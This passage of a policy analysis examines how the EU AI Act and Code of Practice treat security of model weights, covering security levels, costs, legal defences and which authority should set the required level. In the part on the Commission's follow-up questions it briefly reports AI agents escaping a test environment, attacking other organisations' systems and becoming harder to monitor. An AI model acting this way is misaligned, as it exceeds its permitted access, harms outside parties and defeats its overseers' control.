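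RAND's design is real progress since the 2024 verdict, but only for facilities that run models and don't train them. Their software is fixed, their connections are limited and few people may enter, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step, which suggests that "today" refers to the components and not to a finished building.

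Neither design suits a chatbot with millions of users. The network in the SL5 Standard has no publicly accessible parts. This is the main difficulty SL5 poses for a company in the EU market, because Article 55 applies to companies that sell their models, and the best-developed plans for SL5 are for models that few outsiders can access.

### Where the laboratories stand

The most specific public estimate of companies' actual security comes from *Security*, a talk Thiergart (2025) gave in May of that year. She guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few advanced ones might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. She called this her own estimate and noted that companies don't publish the information. As a leader of the SL5 Task Force, she has unusually good contacts with the laboratories, but also an interest in persuading people that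 more work is needed.

Anthropic's policy at the time, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, covered state programmes only if they used broad, non-targeted techniques. The company expected to need a higher standard against states later. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found neither data centres nor laboratories secure enough to keep weights from state-level attackers.

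None of this comes from an audit, and Thiergart's estimate is well over a year old. A company could have reached SL4 since then without telling anyone, but it would be surprising if most had, given how much SL4 changes the way people work.

### The evidence on cost

The table collects the main public statements on money and time.

| Source | Money | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 report on weights | No figure; cost and effort rise significantly with each level | Some SL5 work may take years | Expert interviews |
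| Nevo | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 sites | Two to three years for the national programme | No calculation given |
| Thiergart | No figure | SL5 should be an option within three years, preferably sooner | A goal, not a forecast |
| Thiergart and colleagues | No figure | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then six months to switch on | Workshops with companies and specialists; also a goal |
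| RAND, 2026 design for running models | No figure in its published summary | Construction can start with existing technology | Engineering design |

The only figure in money, Nevo's "tens of billions", is hard to use. It could mean 20 billion or 90 billion, and Nevo doesn't say how many sites it would buy or whether it includes the AI chips, which a company would need anyway. Nobody in the table puts a price on SL4, although an official is more likely to ask for that level.

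The outcome of a case could depend on what the cost figure includes. Take the imagined model with top-level hacking ability, whose theft by a state would cost the public €5 billion. Suppose SL5 cuts the yearly chance that a top-priority operation succeeds from 80% to 40%, which avoids an expected loss of €2 billion a year, and that a suitable data centre costs €30 billion and lasts five years. If the company would have spent €25 billion on an ordinary data centre anyway, the added security costs €1 billion a year and is worth buying. If the company already has a data centre that it can't convert, SL5 costs €6 billion a year, three times the expected loss it avoids, and fails the test. These numbers are invented, but an official would need real ones for the same calculation.

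IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building security in at the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. If they leave radio shielding out of the buildings now under construction, reaching SL5 in 2029 will cost them more than if they had included it.

Chips have the longest lead time. Their makers have to include the security features before they finalise the design for manufacture, so a company that wants better protection has to ask years ahead. Spending more can't shorten the wait by much, so a provider whose model first becomes dangerous enough to need SL5 in 2027 will not have SL5 in place for it.

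### The dispute over lost research speed

RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would slow research, and their estimates of the slowdown varied widely. Some good examples support the more worried experts. Researchers who study a model's internal workings often write small programs, look at the results and revise the code, which they could not do in the weight enclaves. Splitting training between distant sites may become impractical, since large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart thinks that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She adds that official security clearances take too long and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

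Even detecting an intruder can be expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that a company that stops its machines to contain an attack loses valuable computing time, and that familiar monitoring methods may be unable to handle the amount of data involved.

The other side replies that good design avoids most of the loss. Few tasks require direct access to the weights, so most staff can work through restricted interfaces. The SL5 Standard allows remote offices, including in San Francisco, and leaves room for quick experiments outside the enclaves. Its main use case is a company whose AI models do much of the research, so windowless rooms would matter less. Nevo argues that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow companies down, because they can wait to deploy them until the danger justifies it.

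Both sides are guessing, because nobody has published a measurement of the burden. A company could measure it by having one team work under enclave rules for a few months and comparing its output with that of a similar team working without them. Until someone does, the evidence supports only the modest conclusion that the burden would be heavy for the minority who work directly on the weights and much lighter for everyone else.

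The burden on a company also depends partly on its competitors. Nevo points out that a company that slows down alone falls behind, and that a company that neglects security bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft. A common EU requirement would reduce the disadvantage of slowing down only among companies that sell in Europe.

### Impossibility as a defence

If a model is so dangerous that only SL5 would be enough, a provider that has SL4 because SL5 isn't available can appeal to the legal maxim *impossibilium nulla obligatio est* (no one is bound to do the impossible). EU courts recognise the maxim but apply it strictly. For instance, a government that fails to recover an unlawful subsidy has to show that recovery is absolutely impossible, not just difficult or expensive. It must also tell the Commission about the obstacle and suggest a way round it.

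By that standard, "we could not reach SL5" covers several different situations.

| Obstacle | Example | Strength of the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an effective method | Reliable detection of data designed to corrupt a model | Strong, for that measure |
| The measure takes years | Chips that resist physical tampering | Good only if the provider acted when it could first foresee the need |
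| A government has to agree | Encryption devices reserved for governments and their contractors | Good if the provider asked, the government refused, and the provider used the best substitute |
| The measure rules out public sale | A network with no outside connections | Weak, because the provider can decide not to sell |
| The measure is very expensive | A purpose-built data centre | None; cost belongs under proportionality |

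The second row may apply to the most companies. The Code already requires signatories to estimate when their models will reach more dangerous tiers, and the SL5 Standard lists the measures that need an early start. A provider that read both and did not start those measures would itself have made compliance impossible.

A company with a valid excuse for missing one measure is still responsible for the others it could have taken. A provider without tamper-resistant chips, for example, can still reduce the number of copies of the weights, vet its staff and cap how much data leaves its systems.

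The harder objection is that Article 55 never requires the impossible, because it doesn't require anyone to sell a model. A bus company that can't get a vehicle's brakes to work must keep the bus off the road, because the rule about brakes still applies. On this view, a provider should likewise keep a model off the market if nobody can protect it adequately.

That argument is strong but goes a little too far, since it implies that a business can meet almost any duty by closing. The AI Act also lists prohibited practices, and dangerous general-purpose models are not among them. If the legislators had intended "adequate" to ban the most capable models until better security exists, they would probably have said so. A ban is also the heaviest burden the law can impose, so proportionality requires a clear basis for it.

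The better reading of Article 55(1)(d) is therefore that the best available protection can be adequate, even if a strong state might defeat it. Whether the provider may sell the model is a separate question, because the provider must also mitigate systemic risks, and Article 93 lets the Commission ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

### Measure 4.2 and the option of waiting

Signatories of the Code face a stricter requirement. Under Measure 4.2, they proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must first reduce the risks, which can include keeping the model off the market.

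The maxim gives a signatory little help here, because Measure 4.2 sets a condition for going ahead rather than requiring SL5. A company can always comply by waiting. If it pleaded impossibility, it would in effect be arguing that it had no choice but to continue, which is hard to believe of a company that signed voluntarily.

A thief can still steal a model while the company waits to release it, but a model that nobody is using is much easier to protect than one that serves customers. The company can encrypt the weights, store them on disks with no network connection and divide the key among several people. This wouldn't satisfy every SL5 measure, but it would close most of the attack routes that make SL5 so difficult to reach. If the risk were still too high, the company could delete the weights and lose the money it spent on training.

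A signatory can also reduce the harm from a theft instead of its likelihood, for example by releasing a weaker version of the model and keeping the stronger one offline.

Measure 4.2's main weakness is that signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk. A signatory could define a risk as acceptable whenever the signatory's security matches the best available, and Measure 4.2 would then permit everything that the maxim permits. The AI Office would have good grounds to reject this definition, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on what could happen to the public. A 40% chance of a catastrophic theft, for example, would be just as dangerous to the public if nobody knew how to reduce it.

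Providers that haven't signed the Code have made no such promise. They can rely on the more lenient reading of Article 55(1)(d), subject to the Commission's other powers. This gives a company with a very dangerous model a reason not to sign, unless the Office expects similar caution from all providers.

### Needing another government's help

Thiergart thinks companies can reach SL4 without coordinating with governments but that SL5 requires it. In its 2024 report, RAND also expected outside help with the SL5 measures. According to the SL5 Standard, the most highly certified US encryption devices and a programme of trusted chip factories are available only to the US government and its contractors. The standard adds that proper staff vetting may need classified contracts or new legislation.

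Most leading providers are American, so meeting an EU demand for SL5 would depend partly on the US government's cooperation. If the government refused, a company could be in breach of EU law because of a decision it didn't control. If the government helped only some companies, it would be choosing which of them could sell their best models in Europe. A French provider might get help from its own government but would have no claim on American equipment.

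A refusal by a non-EU government should therefore count as a genuine obstacle, on the same terms as a government's plea in a subsidy case. The provider should have asked in good time, kept a record of the answer and used the strongest alternative on the open market. For encryption, that would be two commercially available devices in series, from different makers, as the SL5 Standard specifies. The SL5 Standard leaves open whether these are good enough against the strongest states. The AI Office would have to weigh that risk, which is not the provider's fault.

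A provider that accepts the help, letting an intelligence service vet its staff and supply its equipment, is better protected against every other state but more exposed to the one that service works for. This is a problem for Europe because SL4 and SL5 are meant to keep out foreign intelligence services, and those of the United States are some of the world's best. An official who worries mainly about weapons falling into criminal hands may accept this exposure, but one who worries about European dependence on American technology may not.

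Vetting rules could also conflict with European law. The standard doesn't settle how to screen foreign citizens and staff in offices abroad, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring it calls for. The GDPR would raise similar questions about employees in the EU. A provider can't lawfully meet one EU duty by breaking another, so it may have to keep the weights, and everyone who works on them, outside the EU.

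The AI Office would then have to judge a site that it might never see. Nevo's proposed facilities would belong to the US government and admit only vetted people needed to operate them, so EU inspectors would probably be excluded. Even if a provider truthfully claimed to have the best-protected model in the world, it might be unable to show the AI Office the evidence.

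## Who decides which level is required

The AI Act gives nobody the job of assigning a security level to a model. The provider has to choose first, because it can't build defences without some idea of whom they should stop. Officials, standards bodies and judges can then question that choice, replace it with a general rule or overrule it.

### The provider

Article 55 makes the provider responsible for adequate protection, and a provider that signs the Code of Practice records the level it has chosen in its Security Goal. The provider is well placed to choose because it knows where the copies of the weights are, who can reach them and which attacks its staff have already noticed. It also learns before outsiders what a new model can do.

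But the provider pays for the security, while the public would bear much of the harm from a theft. Suppose €200 million of extra protection would cut the chance of a theft by ten percentage points, and a theft would cost the provider €1 billion and everyone else €10 billion. The provider would save an expected €100 million, so it wouldn't buy the protection, although the total expected saving is €1.1 billion.

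A company's internal rules can reduce this problem a little. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the Code's Commitment 8, lists four responsibilities that signatories must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If different people hold these responsibilities, a product team will find it harder to quietly lower the Security Goal before a launch. Because these people all work for the company, the arrangement protects better against carelessness than against a deliberate decision to save money.

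### The AI Office

The AI Office, as part of the Commission, can challenge the provider's choice. The three main powers cover requests for information (Article 91), evaluations (Article 92) and measures (Article 93). The European Commission's website has the current text of all three articles.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents a provider has drawn up under Article 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For weight security, that could include the threat assessment behind the Security Goal and the results of simulated attacks. In each request, the Commission must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

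If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside evaluators and request access to the model through its programming interface or other "technical means and tools, including source code".

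This kind of access is good for finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but much less useful for judging how well the provider protects the weights. Most of that protection lies in buildings, networks and staff, which an evaluator can't assess by testing the model. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office can inspect premises and interview people when it supervises certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model. Articles 91 to 93 give it no such express power over model providers. The Office might use an inspection of a company's chatbot to look at how the company stores its weights, but the company could object that this was outside the inspection's scope.

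Article 93 also has a gap. One clause lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it doesn't mention Article 55. To request better protection of weights, the Commission seems to need the next clause, which applies only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The drafters may have thought this second clause was enough for systemic-risk models. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) refers to enforcing the obligations through requests for measures, with no exception for Article 55. Still, a provider asked to move from SL3 to SL4 without an evaluation would have an obvious legal argument against the request.

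The Commission could still fine that provider for breaching Article 55. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the only stated condition is that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Proportionality would make it hard for the Commission to use such a drastic measure as a shortcut.

Article 93(3) may provide the most practical power. If, during a "structured dialogue" with the Office, a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A provider might promise to reach SL4 by a certain date and let outsiders test its defences every year. That level would then be legally binding on the provider, and neither side would have to prove what "adequate" means. But a provider has no reason to offer more than it thinks the Office will accept.

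How much the Office accepts will depend partly on how many staff it has. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people worked on AI safety shortly before the enforcement powers took effect. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. With 40 staff, that is roughly three to eight per provider to cover every systemic risk, including theft. The chairs wanted 100 people in the safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

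### The requests of August 2026 and the follow-up

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents providers in their dealings with the Office, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the main question was how laboratories prevent humans or AI from stealing the model. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office's requests covered cybersecurity, physical infrastructure, outside testers' access and the monitoring of models after release. The Office's first use of its powers therefore dealt with Article 55(1)(d), and also with theft by the model itself, which RAND's levels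 don't cover. No public account mentions the Office asking providers which security level they had chosen.

Reports differ on how many companies had to answer. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv applies that figure to separate questions about copyright, and says the safety questions went only to some developers because the Commission was already in close contact with others. Euractiv's version fits better with the chairs' estimate of 5 to 15 providers.

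The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to reply.

The Commission next asked about AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the hosting site Hugging Face, and Anthropic then found three cases of its models entering other organisations' systems. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, which occurred in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

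Although nobody stole any weights in these incidents, they matter for the Security Goal because the Code counts a model that copies itself out as an insider threat, and an agent that can leave its test environment has already got past one barrier. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen also said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. If she is right, providers' greater knowledge of their systems is a weaker reason to let them choose their own goal, at least for this threat.

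By then, the companies had answered the August requests and the Office was analysing the replies. Some October reports said the EU was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but in November Virkkunen described investigations as a possible later step. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any finding about a provider's security.

The incidents also revived the argument over whether the Act covers unreleased models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether it covers a model that escapes during testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von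 OpenAI und Anthropic* points out that the Act's exclusion for testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

Under the official's view, if a thief copied an unreleased model, the Act would start to apply only when the stolen copy did harm in Europe, too late for the provider to protect the weights. Virkkunen has taken a broader view. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* reports her saying that the rules cover the models' lifecycle.

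### A goal that is too low

If a signatory with one of the world's best hacking models named only criminals and insiders in its Security Goal, the Office would probably begin by asking why the company doesn't expect attacks from intelligence services. The European Commission describes such "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first tool of choice. The Office could then request the company's internal threat assessments. If the company's security team had predicted a state attack, the goal would clearly conflict with Measure 6.1.

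The Office can't fine a signatory merely for breaking a voluntary code, so it would still have to show a breach of Article 55. But the signatory would have lost its easiest way of demonstrating compliance, and its own documents would be evidence against it.

A signatory might reply that it "expected" no such attacker, whatever its security team thought. Officials could answer using the approach in the Commission's study of Commitment 8, which interprets the Code much as lawyers interpret legislation, by its wording, context and purpose. The study also considers *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. Measure 6.1 would have little effect if companies could leave out any attacker they found inconvenient.

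The Office may be able to spot a low Security Goal before release. The goal itself can arrive weeks after release, but a signatory must finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and the Office then receives an unredacted copy within five business days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The framework outlines the security planned for each tier of danger, so the Office should have at least a week to notice if a company plans no defence against states for its most dangerous models, although a week is too short to fix the problem.

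### Providers that never signed

Article 55 binds providers that never signed the Code, even though they have no Security Goal for the Office to criticise and send the Office no framework or Model Report. Mätzler describes the alternative to signing as "complying with its three chapters another way". If that description is right, every provider would have to protect against the attackers named in the Code.

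The Act doesn't go that far, because it requires compliance with Article 55 and not with the Code. Refusing to sign the Code therefore gives a provider some legal freedom to argue that a team of ten professionals with €1 million is the wrong attacker for its model. It probably has less freedom than it hopes for, because it would have to persuade officials who have received a different answer from most of its competitors. It should also expect more formal requests, since the Office would start with less information.

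The Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, so it doesn't depend entirely on what providers tell it. The whistleblower tool may be the most valuable for weight security, because an employee can reveal that defences described in a provider's report don't work or don't exist.

### Standards bodies

A harmonised standard could replace much of this case-by-case argument. Under Article 40, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption of conformity can apply to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, which can draw on engineers from many companies and countries, could write SL3 into a standard and add the tests that RAND's scale lacks.

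No such work for general-purpose models seems to be under way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the standards in development focus on high-risk AI systems. Work could have started since that page was written, which was before August 2026, because it describes the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content as unfinished. Even if work has started, a standard would probably take years. The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus tied the delay in the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards, which suggests those standards were progressing slowly.

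Schmitz's worry about industry associations applies here too, because the engineers who know most about protecting frontier models work for the companies that would have to follow the standard. Committees could start from the American drafts for SL3 and SL5 instead of writing everything themselves.

### The Commission's own rules

Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. These carry the same presumption of conformity, and a provider that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. They would come close to a binding minimum set by a public authority.

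The main difficulty is that the Commission can't start with common specifications. According to ai-act-law.eu, it must first ask the standards organisations for a harmonised standard. It can go ahead only if they refuse, miss the deadline or deliver something unsatisfactory, and if there is no suitable standard in the EU's Official Journal and no prospect of one within a reasonable time. For weight security, the Commission would therefore have to request a standard and wait for the attempt to fail.

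The European Commission's *Article 41* also requires the Commission to consult the Act's advisory forum, which adopted its rules of procedure only in November 2026. The Commission must then use an examination procedure, in which representatives of the member states vote. These steps make the decision more legitimate but slower.

Revising the Code would be quicker. Its chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. A new version could restore SL3 or require defences against states for models above a certain tier of danger. But companies could refuse to sign it, and the Office would then know less about their security than it does now.

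The Office could act faster by publishing guidance. Under one of the chapter's recitals, signatories accept that the chapter "is to be interpreted in conjunction and in accordance with" AI Office guidance on the Act. The Office could state in it that a provider whose model reaches a given level of hacking ability should expect intelligence services to attack. Every signatory with such a model would then have to include intelligence services in its Security Goal, without any change to the Code. Companies would complain, with some reason, that the Office was using interpretation to bring back a duty the drafters had removed, and guidance can't bind the courts.

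### National security agencies

Whether a provider should expect a state attack is partly a question of fact, and intelligence agencies are the most likely to know the answer because they learn of operations that never become public. But the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act doesn't affect their powers in that area. No intelligence agency has a formal role in deciding what Article 55 requires.

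ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is easier to involve than a national intelligence service. Agence Europe reports that ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and that Anthropic has offered it access to Claude Mythos. But ENISA is a civilian agency that doesn't run spies, so it can't replace an intelligence service.

Intelligence agencies can still warn a provider or brief the Office. The Code requires a signatory's framework to explain whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, influences the signatory's decision to proceed with a model. A company that received a specific warning would find it hard to justify leaving its Security Goal unchanged.

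Letting agencies choose the level would be much harder to justify, because they often couldn't publish their reasons and EU judges are wary of secret evidence. In the 2013 *Kadi* judgment, about a man on a terrorism sanctions list, the Court of Justice held that if the authorities withhold evidence from the judges, the judges must decide on the material they have. The AI Office could therefore lose a case that rested on a confidential briefing.

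An intelligence agency that hopes to steal foreign models may also be reluctant to reveal how companies can stop such theft. The agencies that know most about attacks on American data centres are probably American, so Europe would depend on what they chose to share.

### The Court of Justice

The Court of Justice ultimately decides what "adequate" means. A provider could challenge a Commission decision in the General Court, the EU's lower court, and then appeal on points of law. A national court could also refer a question to it, as happened in the Bulgarian tax agency case. The judges have no commercial interest in the outcome, and their interpretation would apply equally to signatories and non-signatories.

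But courts can only decide cases that reach them. The Bulgarian judgment came more than four years after the hack, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. If the Commission settles most disputes by making providers' commitments binding, the Court might take even longer to interpret Article 55.

EU judges usually give the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions, although they can cancel, reduce or increase its fines. They are more likely to reject a badly reasoned demand for SL4 than to decide for themselves that a model needs SL4.

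### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Information | Incentives | Legitimacy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Best on its own systems, weaker on state attackers | Saves money by choosing a low level | Weak, since others bear much of the harm | Immediate |
| AI Office, case by case | Can compare providers but has no clear power to inspect their sites | Protects the public but may avoid disputes it could lose | Good, because it has legal powers that courts can review | Weeks for a request, probably months for a measure |
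| Standards bodies | Strong on engineering | Company experts may prefer a level their employers already meet | Mixed, because of industry's influence | Years |
| Commission, through common specifications | Depends on outside experts | Protects the public, under pressure from governments | Strong, because member states vote | Years, and only after a standard fails |
| Revised Code or AI Office guidance | Can draw on signatories' reports | Needs companies to keep signing | Moderate, because the Code is voluntary | Probably months |
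| Intelligence agencies | Best on state attackers, limited on providers' systems | May want to protect their own methods | Weak, because they can't explain their reasons | Fast for a warning |
| Court of Justice | Mostly what the parties submit | No stake in the result | Strongest on the meaning of the law | Years |

The provider and the intelligence agencies have the best information, but neither has a good claim to make the final decision. The Commission has a better claim but less information. Any workable arrangement therefore has to get information from the provider and leave the decision to someone else.

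### A fixed minimum or a reviewed goal

There are two main proposals for who decides which level is required. Under the first, an authority sets a minimum level for all providers or for each tier of danger, as the Code's third draft did with SL3. Under the second, each provider sets its own goal and an authority reviews it, as in the final Code.

Some critics would keep the second arrangement but make the review much tougher. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain call for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, through measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They object that the most demanding duties rely on what providers say about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

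Supporters of a fixed minimum can argue that even a strict review comes too late. By the time officials have challenged a company's weak security goal and got it raised, the model may have been on sale for months. A small office would also have to repeat the argument with every company. RAND's warning that organisations left to themselves reach very different standards supports this side, as does the example of the company that saves money by buying too little protection.

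Those who prefer a reviewed goal can reply that the authority would often choose the wrong level, too low for some models and wastefully high for others. A fixed rule might also prevent companies from finding better methods. A recital in the Code reflects this concern by favouring alternatives that achieve equal or better results at lower cost.

A minimum can avoid much of this if it rises with the danger of the model and specifies attackers instead of techniques. But as long as nobody can reliably verify SL3 or above, an authority that set such a minimum would still have to examine each provider's evidence, so both proposals require case-by-case review.

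The two proposals then differ mainly in who has to justify their position. Under a fixed minimum, a provider that wants less protection must explain why less is enough, whereas under a reviewed goal, the Office must explain why the provider's choice is too low. A fixed minimum is better for dangerous models because the provider has most of the evidence and a financial reason to withhold the parts that hurt its case.

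The Office could introduce something close to this without new legislation by publishing a list of the attackers it expects providers to plan for at each level of danger. A provider could still set a lower goal, but it would have to give its reasons and supporting evidence before release. Providers that hadn't signed the Code could ignore the guidance, though they would know what the Office was likely to ask them.
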